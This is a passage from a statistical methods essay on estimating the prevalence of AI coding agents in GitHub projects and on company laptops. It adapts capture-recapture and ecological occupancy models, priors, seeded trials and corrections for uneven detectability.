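The census by Khosravani and Mockus has more extreme examples. They compared their search of commits with AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. The last column below shows the result of applying the Lincoln–Petersen formula to their counts.

| Agent | Repositories found through pull requests | Found through commits | Found through both | Overlap estimate |
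|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 4,747 | 7,050 | 3,657 | about 9,200 |
| Claude Code | 1,915 | 7,102 | about 1,490 | about 9,100 |
| Codex | 84,704 | 201 | 37 | about 460,000 |

The figures for Devin and Claude Code are at least believable. Devin works through both pull requests and direct commits, so its two lists overlap substantially. The Claude Code counts cover the same months in both lists, but Devin's commits run several months past the pull-request data, so the formula counts some repositories that adopted Devin later as misses.

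The estimate for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is about four times the number of repositories in all of AIDev. Commits revealed Codex in 201 repositories, and pull requests revealed it in 37 of those, or 18%. The estimate comes from assuming that pull requests revealed 18% of all repositories that use Codex. But those 201 don't represent the rest well. Codex often runs in the cloud and submits its work as a pull request. Maintainers then "squash" the request, combining its changes into a single new commit that no longer names the agent. The commit search matched messages that mention Codex's command-line program or describe the change as generated by Codex. It probably found people who run Codex on their own machines, and they have less reason to appear in a list of pull requests.

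The estimate is also fragile because the overlap is small. Another table in the same census gives 102 Codex projects found through commits instead of 201, which would halve the estimate. For Cursor, a coding agent that AIDev found in 12,699 repositories, the commit search found nothing, so the formula divides zero by zero. Chapman's version gives 12,699, which would mean that pull requests had revealed every repository that uses Cursor.

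Robbes and colleagues avoid this problem by treating commits and pull requests as a single detector, which finds a project if either has a trace. They compare the combined result with the files. Merging detectors that depend on each other loses some information, but it removes their dependence from the estimate.

Khosravani and Mockus's two ways of finding Claude Code's commits illustrate positive dependence. Looking up the agent's account found 28,154 commits, or 3.3% of the commits found by either search. Searching commit messages for its signature added about 822,000 more, and 21,971 commits turned up in both searches. The overlap formula gives an estimated total of 1.08 million, which would mean that both searches missed about 230,000.

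That number is very unreliable. A commit that both searches missed has neither the account name nor the signature. Developers can produce one by switching off Claude Code's attribution setting or by committing the agent's work themselves. The overlap among commits that do have a trace can't be used to estimate how many developers do this, so the true number of missed commits could be several times higher.

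### Counting the actions missing from agents' logs

None of these examples has a known true total to check the estimate against. Theodoro built a test with a known total in a study of actions missing from agents' logs. An action here is a tool call that changes stored data or sends data out.

Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions against a working system, and a hidden ledger counted every action. Three records were available for the estimate: the telemetry that the programs sent about their own calls, the access log of the servers that received the calls, and the end state, meaning the stored data and outgoing messages after each run. In the main condition, the relays that carried the telemetry and the access log both stopped at a random moment and restarted 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in none of the records.

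The end state misses actions for a different reason. If an agent creates a record and later deletes it, the end state shows neither action. The sessions were designed so that about two fifths of actions would leave no trace in the end state.

Theodoro merged the telemetry and the access log into one list and used the end state as the other. He calculated the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from the two lists, with a 95% interval that he widened if the pattern of misses varied between sessions. The interval held the true count in 269 of 277 runs, although he had predicted that the method would miss his target of coverage reliably above 90%. The typical error was about four actions, whereas counting every action found in any record fell 22 short in the typical run.

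With only the telemetry and the access log, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the same 277 runs, and the estimates were 54 actions too low on average. One outage stopped both logs at once, so they missed many of the same actions and their overlap was much too large. Two logs whose relays failed at different times might do better, but the study didn't test that.

Theodoro planned 300 runs, but his checks removed 23 before the analysis, mostly because calls ran late, leaving 277. The power log of the laptop that hosted the test links most of the 23 to times when it had gone to sleep or was low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300 runs, or 90%, and the margin of error extends below the target. Twenty of the excluded runs left complete records, and the interval held the true count in 19 of them. Counting those 19 as successes gives 288 of 300,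 though he did this calculation after seeing the main results. Excluding the runs probably didn't make the method look much better. A greater limitation is that all the runs came from one test system and reused the same 216 recorded sessions, so they provide less evidence than 277 unrelated trials would.

In four earlier studies, Theodoro took complete logs and simulated the loss of entries to see when the method fails. The most worrying failures came without warning. In one case, when he made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the end state couldn't show, the share of intervals that contained the true count fell from 95% to 19%, although the intervals were barely wider. Coverage recovered to 91% when the excess loss reached 80%, but only because the average interval had grown from 39 actions wide to about 1,900.

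He concludes that the method works when six conditions hold, which an auditor has to check by examining how the system works, because a violation won't show in the estimate. The table gives each condition, what happened when it didn't hold, and its counterpart in a survey of laptops.

| Condition | Result when it failed | Counterpart for laptops |
|---|---|---|
| No trusted counter of all actions is available | With such a counter, no estimate is needed | The company has no complete register of agents |
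| Records of the same action match exactly | 40% of intervals held the true count in one environment, against 95% with exact matching | The team matches laptops by serial number |
| At least two logs list every action on every route, and no log loses a whole batch at once | 76% when a batch tool hid individual actions; 47% when logs lost batches whole | Both detectors can recognise every kind of agent in the definition |
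| One record is of a different kind | 10 of 277 intervals held the true count | The team pairs a settings scan with network data, not with another settings scan |
| Actions that the logs lose are as visible in that record as other actions | 19% | Agents without settings files use the network as visibly as the rest |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% when logs lost 12 actions in a row | The margin of error allows for detectors that miss whole teams |

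The equal-visibility condition is a form of independence, and it seems the hardest to meet. A home-made agent has no standard settings file, and it may contact a model on the company's own servers, which a network scan might not recognise. Pairing different kinds of evidence helps only if each kind misses different agents.

The main test met all six conditions together, so it can't show how much each contributes. It also estimated how many actions took place in one system. A team estimating prevalence has to match laptops instead of log entries, which is easier, but it usually has no hidden ledger for checking how well the method worked.

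### Limits on the estimate when independence is doubtful

Surveyors can't tell from two lists alone whether the lists are independent. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, call the assumption of independence untestable and often implausible. But surveyors may know roughly how strong the dependence could be, and Sun and colleagues show how to use that knowledge to calculate a range for the estimate.

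They measure dependence with an odds ratio. Write d for the true number of units that both detectors missed. Then

odds ratio = (a × d) / (b × c)

The odds ratio is 1 if the detectors are independent, above 1 if they tend to find and miss the same units, and below 1 if each tends to find what the other misses. Rearranging gives

d = odds ratio × (b × c / a)

So the true number of missed units is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of that number multiplied by the odds ratio. If surveyors are confident that the odds ratio is between 1 and 2, the true number is between the Lincoln–Petersen estimate and twice that estimate, apart from sampling error. Sun and colleagues add confidence intervals that allow for sampling error. They developed the method to estimate the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels, where the available samples were unlikely to be independent.

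Applied to the GitHub projects, the formula gives these results.

| Odds ratio | Prevalence, new projects | Prevalence, older projects | New ÷ older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 30% | 2.5 |
| 1 (independent) | 76% | 33% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 39% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 89% | 52% | 1.7 |

The figure for new projects is less sensitive to the assumption because the detectors found most of those projects. In the older projects, the estimated number missed is a quarter of the number with any trace, so doubling it changes the figure more. The comparison between the groups also depends on whether the odds ratio is the same in both. If it were 1 for new projects and 4 for older ones, agents would be only about one and a half times as common in new projects.

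The .gitignore comparison helps indicate which rows are plausible. If the commit detector does as badly in projects with no file traces as in those that keep their agent files private, the odds ratio is about 1.9 in both new and older projects. A range of 1 to 2 therefore seems reasonable, which would put prevalence at 76% to 80% in new projects and 33% to 39% in older ones. The upper limits are less certain than the lower ones because developers who hide everything may be more thorough than those who only list a file in .gitignore.

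Theodoro knew the true counts in his runs, so he could calculate the odds ratio that would have made each estimate exact. The median was 1.04, and half of the runs fell between 0.83 and 1.29. He designed his two lists to fail for different reasons, so a survey that uses whatever scanners a company already owns should allow for a wider range.

A third detector can help, but surveyors still need an assumption about the agents that all three miss. Three detectors produce eight possible patterns of hits and misses, and surveyors can count the agents in every pattern except the one where all three miss. From those seven counts, they can estimate how strongly the results of each pair of detectors depend on each other. They usually assume that this dependence is the same whether or not the third detector found the agent.

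Dulce Rubio and Kennedy propose a weaker assumption that is easier to judge. Two detectors need to be independent only among the units that all the others missed, after the analyst accounts for the units' known characteristics. Suppose a company also has its vendors' billing records, which reveal most commercial agents. The settings scan and the network scan then need to be independent only among laptops that don't appear in those records. Commercial agents, which tend to show up in both scans, would distort the overlap less. The team could also run the calculation separately for engineers and for other staff, so that it compares laptops with similar users.

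The safest method to combine with a scan is an inspection of laptops chosen at random. A random draw is equally likely to select a laptop whose agent is easy to find and one whose agent is well hidden, so the two lists are independent even if the scanner finds some agents far more easily than others. Suppose a scan flags 120 of 1,000 laptops, and technicians who thoroughly examine a random 100 find agents on 40 of them, 12 of which the scan had flagged. The scanner's estimated detection probability is 12/40, or 0.3, and the estimated number of laptops with an agent is 120 / 0.3, or 400. The inspection alone would have given the same total, since it found agents on 40% of the sample, but comparing the lists also gives the scanner's detection probability, which the team can use in later surveys of similar laptops. Because that probability is based on only 40 laptops with agents, its 95% interval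 is wide, from 0.18 to 0.45. The calculation also assumes that the technicians find every agent, including scripts that the laptops' owners wrote themselves.

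## Setting detection probability from priors and seeded trials

A security team sometimes has the results of one scan and no way to repeat it, for instance because the company has since replaced the laptops. If it also has no second detector or inspection to compare the scan with, it must get the detection probability p from outside the survey. It can do this by setting a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each value of p is, made before looking at the results.

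### What one scan leaves open

Suppose one scan flags 60 of 500 laptops, or 12%, and never flags a laptop without an agent. The expected share flagged is the prevalence times the detection probability, ψ × p, so the estimated prevalence is 0.12 / p. The first three rows of the table set p to 0.375, the rate Canale and Soulis measured for their intermittent agent, and to the two ends of its 95% interval.

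| Detection probability (p) | Prevalence (ψ) | Laptops with an agent | Missed | Share of the 440 "clean" laptops that have an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 52% | 261 | 201 | 46% |
| 0.375 | 32% | 160 | 100 | 23% |
| 0.54 | 22% | 111 | 51 | 12% |
| 1 | 12% | 60 | 0 | 0% |

With no information on p, 12% is again only a minimum for prevalence, ignoring sampling error. But the team can rule out values of p much below 0.12, because they would imply a prevalence above 100%.

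That limit on p is occasionally useful. If agents worked only a fifth of the time, as in the earlier example, p would be 0.075, and a 12% result would imply a prevalence of 160%. So either the agents on these laptops work about a third of the time or more, or they are easier to find than the test agent.

### Turning 40 trials into a prior

In a seeded trial, a team places known agents on laptops and counts how many the scanner finds. Ecologists have run similar trials. In *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, Miller et al. (2011) broadcast recorded calls of the southern leopard frog to simulate surveys of sites whose true state they knew.

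A beta distribution is a convenient way to write the result as a prior. Beta(a, b) gives each value of p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), so Beta(1, 1) is flat. Each detection adds one to a, and each miss adds one to b. Starting from Beta(1, 1), 15 detections and 25 misses give Beta(16, 26), which has a mean of 16/42, or 0.38, and 95% of its weight between 0.24 and 0.53.

The team then combines this prior with the scan. If it treats every prevalence as equally plausible beforehand, the weight of any pair of values is proportional to

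(ψp)^60 × (1−ψp)^440 × p^15 × (1−p)^25

The first two factors measure how well the pair fits the scan, and the last two are the prior on p. Adding up the weights over all values of p gives the posterior distribution of prevalence, meaning what the team should believe after the scan. Its median is 33%, and its 95% interval runs from 22% to 56%.

The scan barely changes the estimate of p, lowering its mean from 0.38 to 0.37. The mean falls only because a wider range of prevalences fits a 12% result when p is low. Scanning more laptops therefore helps very little, while running more trials helps a good deal. The table assumes that the share flagged stays at 12% and the share of successful trials at 37.5%.

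| Laptops scanned | Seeded trials | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 22% to 56% |
| 50,000 | 40 | 23% to 53% |
| 500 | 400 | 25% to 42% |

### Why a flat prior is not neutral

If a team has no trials and uses a flat prior for p as well, the median prevalence in the example is 35%, with an interval from 12% to 95%. The interval reasonably reflects the uncertainty, but the median is misleading. It is close to the 33% from the seeded trials only by coincidence. It is about the square root of 0.12, the fraction of laptops flagged, and would be the same for any scanner that flagged 60 of 500 laptops.

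Whether a prior is flat also depends on the scale. Analysts who use covariates usually work with the logits of p and ψ, and often give each logit a very wide normal distribution as a default prior. If each prior has a variance of 1,000, nearly all the posterior weight in the example is split evenly between a prevalence close to 12% and one close to 100%.

Even with repeat surveys, the estimate can depend heavily on the choice of prior. Lele (2015), in *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management*, reanalysed the American toad records from MacKenzie and colleagues, using the first three visits to 27 sites. Volunteers had heard toads at 37% of the sites. Estimated occupancy was 56% with one supposedly uninformative prior and 80% with another. The probability that a site with no detections had toads was 0.30 with the first prior and 0.67 with the second. Lele prefers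 a prior based on expert opinion, because readers can see it and challenge it.

### Where the prior comes from

The 15 detections in 40 scans provide a weaker prior than 40 independent trials would, because all 40 scans tested the same agent on the same laptop. Testing 40 different agents on 40 laptops drawn from the survey's list would be much more informative.

The mix of agents in the trial also affects the estimate. Suppose a scanner finds commercial agents with probability 0.6 and home-made ones with probability 0.1. A trial with equal numbers of each would give a detection probability p of 0.35 and a prevalence of 34%. If four in five of the real agents are home-made, the correct p is 0.2 and the correct prevalence is 60%.

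Seeded agents tend to be easier to find than real ones, which makes the estimate of p too high and the estimate of prevalence too low. The intermittent agent contacted Anthropic's reserved addresses, so a connection was enough to identify it. If it had used a provider on a shared network, the scanner would have needed to catch a connection and a command shell at the same instant, which happened in only 4 of the 40 scans. Canale and Soulis also tested an agent that reached its model through a relay written into its code, one that ran for five seconds, and one inside Windows's Linux subsystem. Their scanner found none of these three.

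Scan timing can inflate p just as much. The main bench's scans detected 12 out of 12 agents, but they were made seconds after the agents started. A team that used that result as its prior would estimate prevalence at 13%. It would get a better estimate of p by installing the seeded agents several days before the survey and having them work and sit idle as real ones do. The people running the scan shouldn't know which laptops have seeded agents.

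Some ecologists use confirmed cases instead of seeding. *Using areas of known occupancy to identify sources of variation* estimated the chance of detecting vultures from surveys of known breeding territories, excluding any territory that changed status during the year. This avoids the need for imitations, but it includes only cases that somebody has already found. On a company's laptops, the confirmed agents will mostly be the approved products, which a scanner probably finds more easily than a script that nobody declared.

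A closely checked subsample, such as the random inspection of 100 laptops described earlier, includes hidden agents in their true proportion only if the team chooses the laptops properly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the checked items by the same random design as the survey and giving them the same weights, because error rates from a conveniently chosen set can be wrong for the whole population. The method in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* instead selects the records that are most informative for an expert to check. This saves work within its own model, but the scanner's success rate on those records is not an estimate of p.

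The check must also use better evidence than the scan. Canale and Soulis compared their scanner with a separate inventory script on one workstation, and the two agreed on all nine expected tools. They point out that the script reads the same kinds of sources, so the comparison tests the scanner's logic but doesn't provide independent ground truth. Both would miss an agent that leaves no trace in those sources.

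Small subsamples can leave p almost unknown. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated quality check on a food-ordering agent with a full human review of the same conversations. In one batch the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, or 22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%. Dividing a count by each end of that interval gives estimates that differ almost ninefold. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The estimated p for that batch is zero, so correcting the check's count means dividing zero by zero, which gives no estimate.

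Using results from another fleet requires no new trials, but p depends on the method and setting as well as on the thing detected. For sambar deer in the same part of Australia, Gormley and colleagues estimated a detection probability of 0.75 for a search for tracks and other signs, 0.36 for a transect of droppings and 0.30 for a camera. Correcting a camera survey with 0.75 instead of 0.30 would give only 40% as many occupied sites. Even with the same detector, later processing can reduce p, as it did for Kasmi and colleagues' solar-panel detection software. Correcting for misses with the software's benchmark figure would have made the total 27% too low.

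Researchers who take an error rate from one set of cases often can't check that it holds for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs in a checked set, and the researchers allowed for the small sample by redrawing that rate at random 10,000 times. But the set had no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so the researchers assumed that the rate held for those too, an assumption they call plausible but untested. More trials don't remove this kind of doubt. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a larger calibration sample would narrow its interval but leave the underlying assumption in place. The same is true of the interval from 400 seeded trials in the table above.

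If none of these sources is available, a team can ask people who know the scanner for their best guess of the detection probability and how many trials' worth of evidence that guess should count as. A guess of 0.4 that counts as ten trials becomes a Beta(4, 6) prior, with 95% of its weight between 0.14 and 0.70. Security engineers may guess too high because their experience comes mainly from agents that somebody found.

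### Can covariates replace the prior?

Some ecologists have argued that one survey is enough if the surveyors record the right covariates. In *Dealing with detection error in site occupancy surveys*, Lele, Moreno and Bayne (2012) proposed such a method for old data sets, surveys too expensive to repeat, and cases where closure or independence fails. It uses one set of covariates for occupancy and another for detection, and the two sets differ by at least one covariate.

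The method infers the detection probability, p, from how the flagged share levels off. Suppose prevalence is the same on all laptops, but p rises with the number of hours the owner has used the laptop before the scan. The first four hours of use raise the flagged share from 3.6% to 15%, a factor of 4.2, and the next four raise it to 26%, a factor of only 1.8. If p follows the usual logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches 1, this slowdown means p is already high after eight hours. The fitted curve gives p = 0.88 at that point, which implies a prevalence of 30%.

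*Estimates from non-replicated population surveys rely on critical assumptions* (Knape and Korner-Nievergelt, 2015) replied that the result depends on the assumed curve. If p levels off at 0.5 instead of 1, a prevalence of 60% fits the same data exactly.

| Hours of use before the scan | p if it approaches 1 | Flagged if ψ = 30% | p if it approaches 0.5 | Flagged if ψ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
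| 0 | 0.12 | 3.6% | 0.06 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 15% | 0.25 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 26% | 0.44 | 26% |

Sólymos and Lele (2015), in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, accepted the mathematics and stated the condition their method needs. Loosely, at least one covariate must be continuous rather than categorical, and the curve's shape must determine its height. They argued that most curves researchers use meet this condition, and that every statistical method depends on assumptions nobody can fully check. Repeat surveys, for example, depend on closure, which often fails. In their simulations, a repeat-visit method for estimating animal numbers also gave biased results when detection probability had a ceiling below 1.

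That last point is fair, but researchers' frequent use of a curve is weak evidence that detection often follows it. In *On assumptions behind estimates of abundance from counts at multiple sites* (2016), Knape and Korner-Nievergelt added that some curves without a ceiling, which run all the way from 0 to 1, also cause the problem. They concluded that single-visit counts contain essentially no information about absolute numbers, and that surveyors need more direct data on detection.

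Stoudt (2020), in *A Statistical Investigation of Species Distribution Models and Communication of Statistics*, proposes settling such arguments by simulating surveys of 100, 1,000 and 100,000 sites and fitting a curve flexible enough to take almost any shape. If even the largest survey doesn't lead to a single answer, the data lack the information to determine one, and any answer from a stricter curve comes from the choice of curve. Stoudt calls this artificial identifiability. *Integrated distance sampling models for simple point counts* (2024), citing later work by Stoudt and colleagues, treats it as settled that ecologists can't estimate true occupancy without repeat visits.

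For AI agents, the sceptics have the better case. If a scanner can't identify some agents, we should expect its detection probability to stay below 1 however long their owners have been at work. Many of the covariates that a company records, such as operating system, team and administrator rights, are categories, so they don't meet Sólymos and Lele's own condition. Sólymos and Lele also concede that estimating occupancy from a single survey is "extremely difficult", because a record of hits and misses contains little information. Covariates can still show relative differences in detection between scans, but the level of p has to come from another source.

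### Reporting a result that depends on the prior

The team should write down its priors before it sees the scan results, because afterwards it will be easy to favour the one that gives a convenient answer. It should then report the result under at least three priors that informed people could defend, and give the source of each. For the 60 flagged laptops, the results might look like this.

| Prior on p | Median prevalence | 95% interval |
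|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 agents found just after starting, Beta(13, 1) | 13% | 10% to 18% |
| 15 of 40 scans of a working agent, Beta(16, 26) | 33% | 22% to 56% |
| The same, but agents work only half the time | 66% | 43% to 95% |
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 35% | 12% to 95% |

All four priors support the conclusion that at least one laptop in ten has an agent, but not all of them support the claim that most laptops do.

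For any other claim, the team can work out the value of p at which it stops being true. For example, prevalence exceeds 20% only if p is below 0.12 / 0.2, or 0.6. Readers who doubt the priors can instead judge whether the scanner finds fewer than 60% of agents in one attempt. It probably does, based on the evidence from the intermittent agent.

Even if the detection probability p is too uncertain to estimate how common agents are, the team can compare groups as long as p is the same in each. For example, if the scan flags 24% of engineers' laptops and 6% of sales staff's, equal p would mean that agents are about four times as common among engineers. The team should say why it believes p is equal, because engineers may well write more of the scripts that scanners miss.

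In the main analysis of their audit of French solar records, Kasmi and colleagues found 25 areas where the grid operator's records were missing capacity, 228 megawatts in total. They repeated the analysis under other assumptions about the detector's errors. Under the most conservative combination, 18 areas remained, with 172 megawatts missing, and they looked for causes only in those 18. They made no claim about the 3.3% national gap between their estimate and the records, because it varied too much with the assumptions.

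## Agents that are harder to detect than others

Some agents, such as home-made scripts, are harder to find because they leave fewer traces. Statisticians use the term heterogeneity for unmodelled differences between units in the detection probability, p. Heterogeneity makes the basic occupancy model underestimate prevalence, and the scan results may show no sign of the problem.

### How easy agents set the estimated p

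Suppose 400 of 1,000 laptops have an agent. On 200 of them the agent is a commercial product, which a scan finds with probability 0.6. On the other 200 it is a home-made script, which a scan finds with probability 0.1. The true average of p is therefore 0.35. The basic model would, on average, give these results.

| Scans per laptop | Commercial agents found | Scripts found | Naive estimate | Estimated p | Estimated prevalence |
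|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 168 | 38 | 21% | 0.53 | 26% |
| 5 | 198 | 82 | 28% | 0.48 | 29% |
| 10 | 200 | 130 | 33% | 0.42 | 33% |
| 20 | 200 | 176 | 38% | 0.37 | 38% |

The model estimates p from laptops with at least one hit. After five scans, there are 700 of these, and 600 have the commercial product. The model therefore estimates that five scans miss about 4% of agents, but they actually miss 30%. It also estimates a 1.5% chance that a laptop with five clean scans has an agent, when the true figure is 17%.

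The estimate improves with more scans only because the scans find more of the scripts. By the tenth scan, the model adds almost nothing to the naive estimate.

With two scans per laptop, a short formula gives the size of the error. The model estimates p as the share of hits that the other scan repeated. A laptop produces 2p hits on average and two hits with probability p², so in a large sample

estimated p = (mean of p²) / (mean of p)

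estimated prevalence = true prevalence × (mean of p)² / (mean of p²)

The mean of p² exceeds the square of p's mean by the variance of p, so the estimate is too low whenever p varies between laptops. For the 1,000 laptops, the formula gives 40% × 0.1225 / 0.185, or 26%.

In their review, Wyngaarden and DeMarche report a mean p of 0.46 for plants, with a standard deviation of 0.22, which gives an idea of how much p could plausibly vary between agents. If it varied that much, two scans would give an estimate of 33% when the true prevalence was 40%.

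Only lasting differences between agents cause this bias, so random idle spells don't cause it if they lower the detection probability p equally for every agent. Rhinehart and colleagues found something similar in simulated birds. Detection was most uneven among birds that stayed near one spot, because some were close to the observer on every visit and others were always far away. Birds that moved around more had more similar chances of being detected.

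### Two landscapes that look the same

The two bird landscapes described earlier, from Rhinehart and colleagues, show why a short survey can't reveal the problem. Birds occupy 50% of sites in the first landscape, where p is always 0.8, and 80% in the second, where p varies. The original example drew the varying p from a Beta(0.4, 0.4) distribution, which makes the data from the two landscapes nearly match after two visits. A Beta(1/3, 1/3) distribution, which also puts p near 0 or 1 at most sites, makes them match exactly.

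That distribution has a mean p of 1/2 and a mean p² of 2/5. In the second landscape, two visits to a site therefore both produce a detection with probability 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. Exactly one does with probability 0.8 × 2 × (0.5 − 0.4), or 16%, which leaves 52% for no detections. The first landscape gives the same probabilities: 0.5 × 0.64 = 32% for two detections, 0.5 × 0.32 = 16% for one, and 52% for none.

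| Detections at a site | Two surveys, 50% occupied | Two surveys, 80% occupied | Three surveys, 50% occupied | Three surveys, 80% occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% | 50.4% | 48% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 4.8% | 12% |
| 2 | 32% | 32% | 19.2% | 12% |
| 3 | | | 25.6% | 28% |

After two surveys, the basic model estimates 50% for both landscapes and fits both perfectly, so surveying even a million sites would not tell them apart. A third survey would, because 4.8% of sites in the first landscape have exactly one detection, compared with 12% in the second. No single value of p can produce the last column. The basic model's best fit to that column predicts one, two and three detections at 7%, 22% and 23% of sites, so a survey of 100 sites would probably reveal the mismatch.

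Most real differences in detectability are smaller and take longer to notice. Rhinehart and colleagues simulated 9,000 surveys of 200 sites each, and needed more than six visits per site to identify uneven detectability in at least half of the data sets. In recordings of real birds, identifying it took 3 visits for the wood thrush, 7 for the American woodcock and 14 for the eastern whip-poor-will. Most occupancy studies make five visits or fewer. If a security team's model passes a goodness-of-fit test after three scans, that is therefore only weak evidence that its agents are equally easy to detect. In the simulations, the errors were largest with few visits, when the tests were least likely to detect a problem.

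### What each remedy assumes

The simplest remedy is to add covariates for p. This assumes that laptops with the same recorded characteristics have nearly equal detection probabilities, a demanding condition. Suppose half of the 1,000 laptops belong to engineers, and 40% of the laptops in each half have an agent. Scripts make up 80% of the engineers' agents and 20% of everyone else's. If the team fits prevalence and p separately for each half after two scans, it will estimate prevalence at 20% for engineers and 34% for the rest. The overall estimate rises only from 26% to 27%, because each half still contains both scripts and other agents.

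It works better to give each kind of agent its own detection history for every laptop, as ecologists do for each species. A laptop where no scan found a script has a row of zeros for scripts. In the example, this gives the correct 20% for each kind on average, though with five scans the margin of error for scripts is about eight percentage points. The method assumes that the scanner can tell the kinds apart and that p varies little within each kind. The team also has to work out how many laptops have both kinds.

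A mixture model needs no covariates. It treats each unit's p as a random draw from a distribution, which it estimates along with prevalence. The distribution might have two classes, one easy to detect and one hard, or it might be a beta distribution. The method assumes that the analyst has chosen the right family of distributions, and it needs more surveys. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, proved that the data can determine a beta distribution only if there are at least three surveys per unit, and a mixture of m classes only if there are at least 2m surveys per unit.

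The Royle–Nichols model explains differences in p by differences in number. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, started from the fact that a site with more animals is easier to recognise as occupied. If a laptop has n agents and a scan finds each one independently with probability r, the scan finds at least one with probability

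p = 1 − (1−r)ⁿ

If a survey detects each agent independently with probability r = 0.3, its chance of detecting at least one agent on a laptop is 0.30 when the laptop has one agent, 0.51 when it has two and 0.66 when it has three. The model assumes that the number of agents per laptop follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so prevalence, the share of laptops with at least one agent, is 1 − e^(−λ). The model therefore estimates both the number of agents and the number of laptops that have one.

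The Poisson distribution fits if people install agents independently of one another and at the same average rate on every laptop, but it will fit badly if someone who has tried one agent is likely to try three more. The Royle–Nichols model also assumes that every agent is equally easy to find. When both assumptions hold, even the basic model's estimate is only slightly too low. At a prevalence of 40% and r = 0.3, it would estimate 37% after two scans. But in the example of commercial products and scripts, where every affected laptop has exactly one agent, the Royle–Nichols model would estimate 27%, barely better than the basic model's 26%. In the lecture slides *Estimating abundance from occupancy data*, Ridout warns that the Royle–Nichols model's results may be sensitive to assumptions that are difficult or impossible to verify.

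Rhinehart and colleagues fitted all three models to their simulated surveys. The table shows the average error relative to true occupancy.

| Visits per site | Basic model | Royle–Nichols | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% too low | 7% too low | 28% too high |
| 20 | 3% too low | 9% too high | less than 1% too low |

With five visits, the beta mixture's average error was already within 5%, but individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37%. It also failed more often by estimating that nearly every site was occupied, as it did for most lengths of the real wood thrush records. For a survey with five scans per laptop, it seems sensible to fit both the beta mixture and the basic model and treat a large gap between them as a warning, without assuming that the higher estimate is better.

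### Models that fit equally well and disagree

Even the best-fitting of several models can give the wrong population size. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it predict exactly the same data. Link studied animal counts, but the problem is the same for prevalence, since both depend on how many members of a group no survey detected.

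In a reply published with the proof by Holzmann and colleagues, Link gave an example with four surveys. In a version with 1,000 laptops, four scans might find agents on 260 laptops, 112 of them once, 72 twice, 48 three times and 28 four times. Two descriptions of p predict these counts exactly.

| Distribution of p | Share of agents that four scans find | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for three quarters of agents, 0.75 for the rest | 76% | 34% |
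| Beta(1/2, 3/2) | 51% | 51% |

The basic model estimates a prevalence of 29%, but the analyst can reject it because it predicts only about 11 laptops with four hits. The other two models fit the data equally closely, so the analyst can't tell which has the right prevalence by comparing their AIC (a model-selection score) or by surveying more laptops.

Holzmann and colleagues replied to Link that population size is identifiable once the analyst chooses a family of distributions for p, such as the beta distributions. Link accepted the mathematics but found it "not very reassuring", because analysts usually choose a family for convenience. Both are right, but Link's point matters more for agents. Nobody has measured how p varies across a company's agents, so there is no evidence for preferring a beta distribution to a two-class model.

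Models that predict the same data can imply different totals, and the size of the difference depends on how many agents are nearly undetectable. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) compares two distributions that predict identical data and allow detection probabilities very close to zero. When five surveys found 100 animals, one distribution implied that 83 had been missed and the other 156. In another example, every animal had at least a 5% chance of appearing in one of six surveys. The two distributions again predicted identical data, but they implied 15 and 22 missed animals, so the totals differed by only about 6%. Making the hardest agents easier to detect, for instance by adding a different kind of evidence, therefore improves the estimate more than using a more flexible model.

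Some information survives even if the analyst assumes nothing about the distribution. Write f₁ for the number of units with exactly one hit and f₂ for the number with exactly two. With K surveys, and apart from sampling error,

units missed ≥ (K−1)/(2K) × f₁² / f₂

Ecologists know this as Chao's lower bound. In the example of 260 laptops, it gives at least 3/8 × 112² / 72, or about 65, missed laptops. Prevalence is therefore at least about 33%, well above the naive 26%, and both descriptions of p in the table satisfy this bound. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012) likewise found in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that certain estimates of the undetected share converge to a lower bound when the distribution is unspecified. False alarms can push the bound above the true value, because most of them add to f₁.

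### Agents that no repeat can reveal

In the extreme case, the detection probability p is zero. Wyngaarden and DeMarche surveyed snorkelwort by sight, but the plant can survive as dormant seed. If a pool held only seed for a whole season, even the most careful observer would record a zero on every visit. Endpoint scanners, which examine the machine they run on, also cannot detect some classes of agent.

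With p = 0, the chance that all K scans miss the agent is (1−0)^K = 1 for any K. A laptop with an undetectable agent therefore has the same detection history as a laptop with none, and the occupancy model counts it as unoccupied. The model estimates only the prevalence of detectable agents, ψ_d. Link notes that analysts usually dismiss this problem by saying that they estimate only the observable part of the population. That is fair if the report says so, but a reader who sees "40% of laptops have an agent" will not assume that the figure covers only detectable agents.

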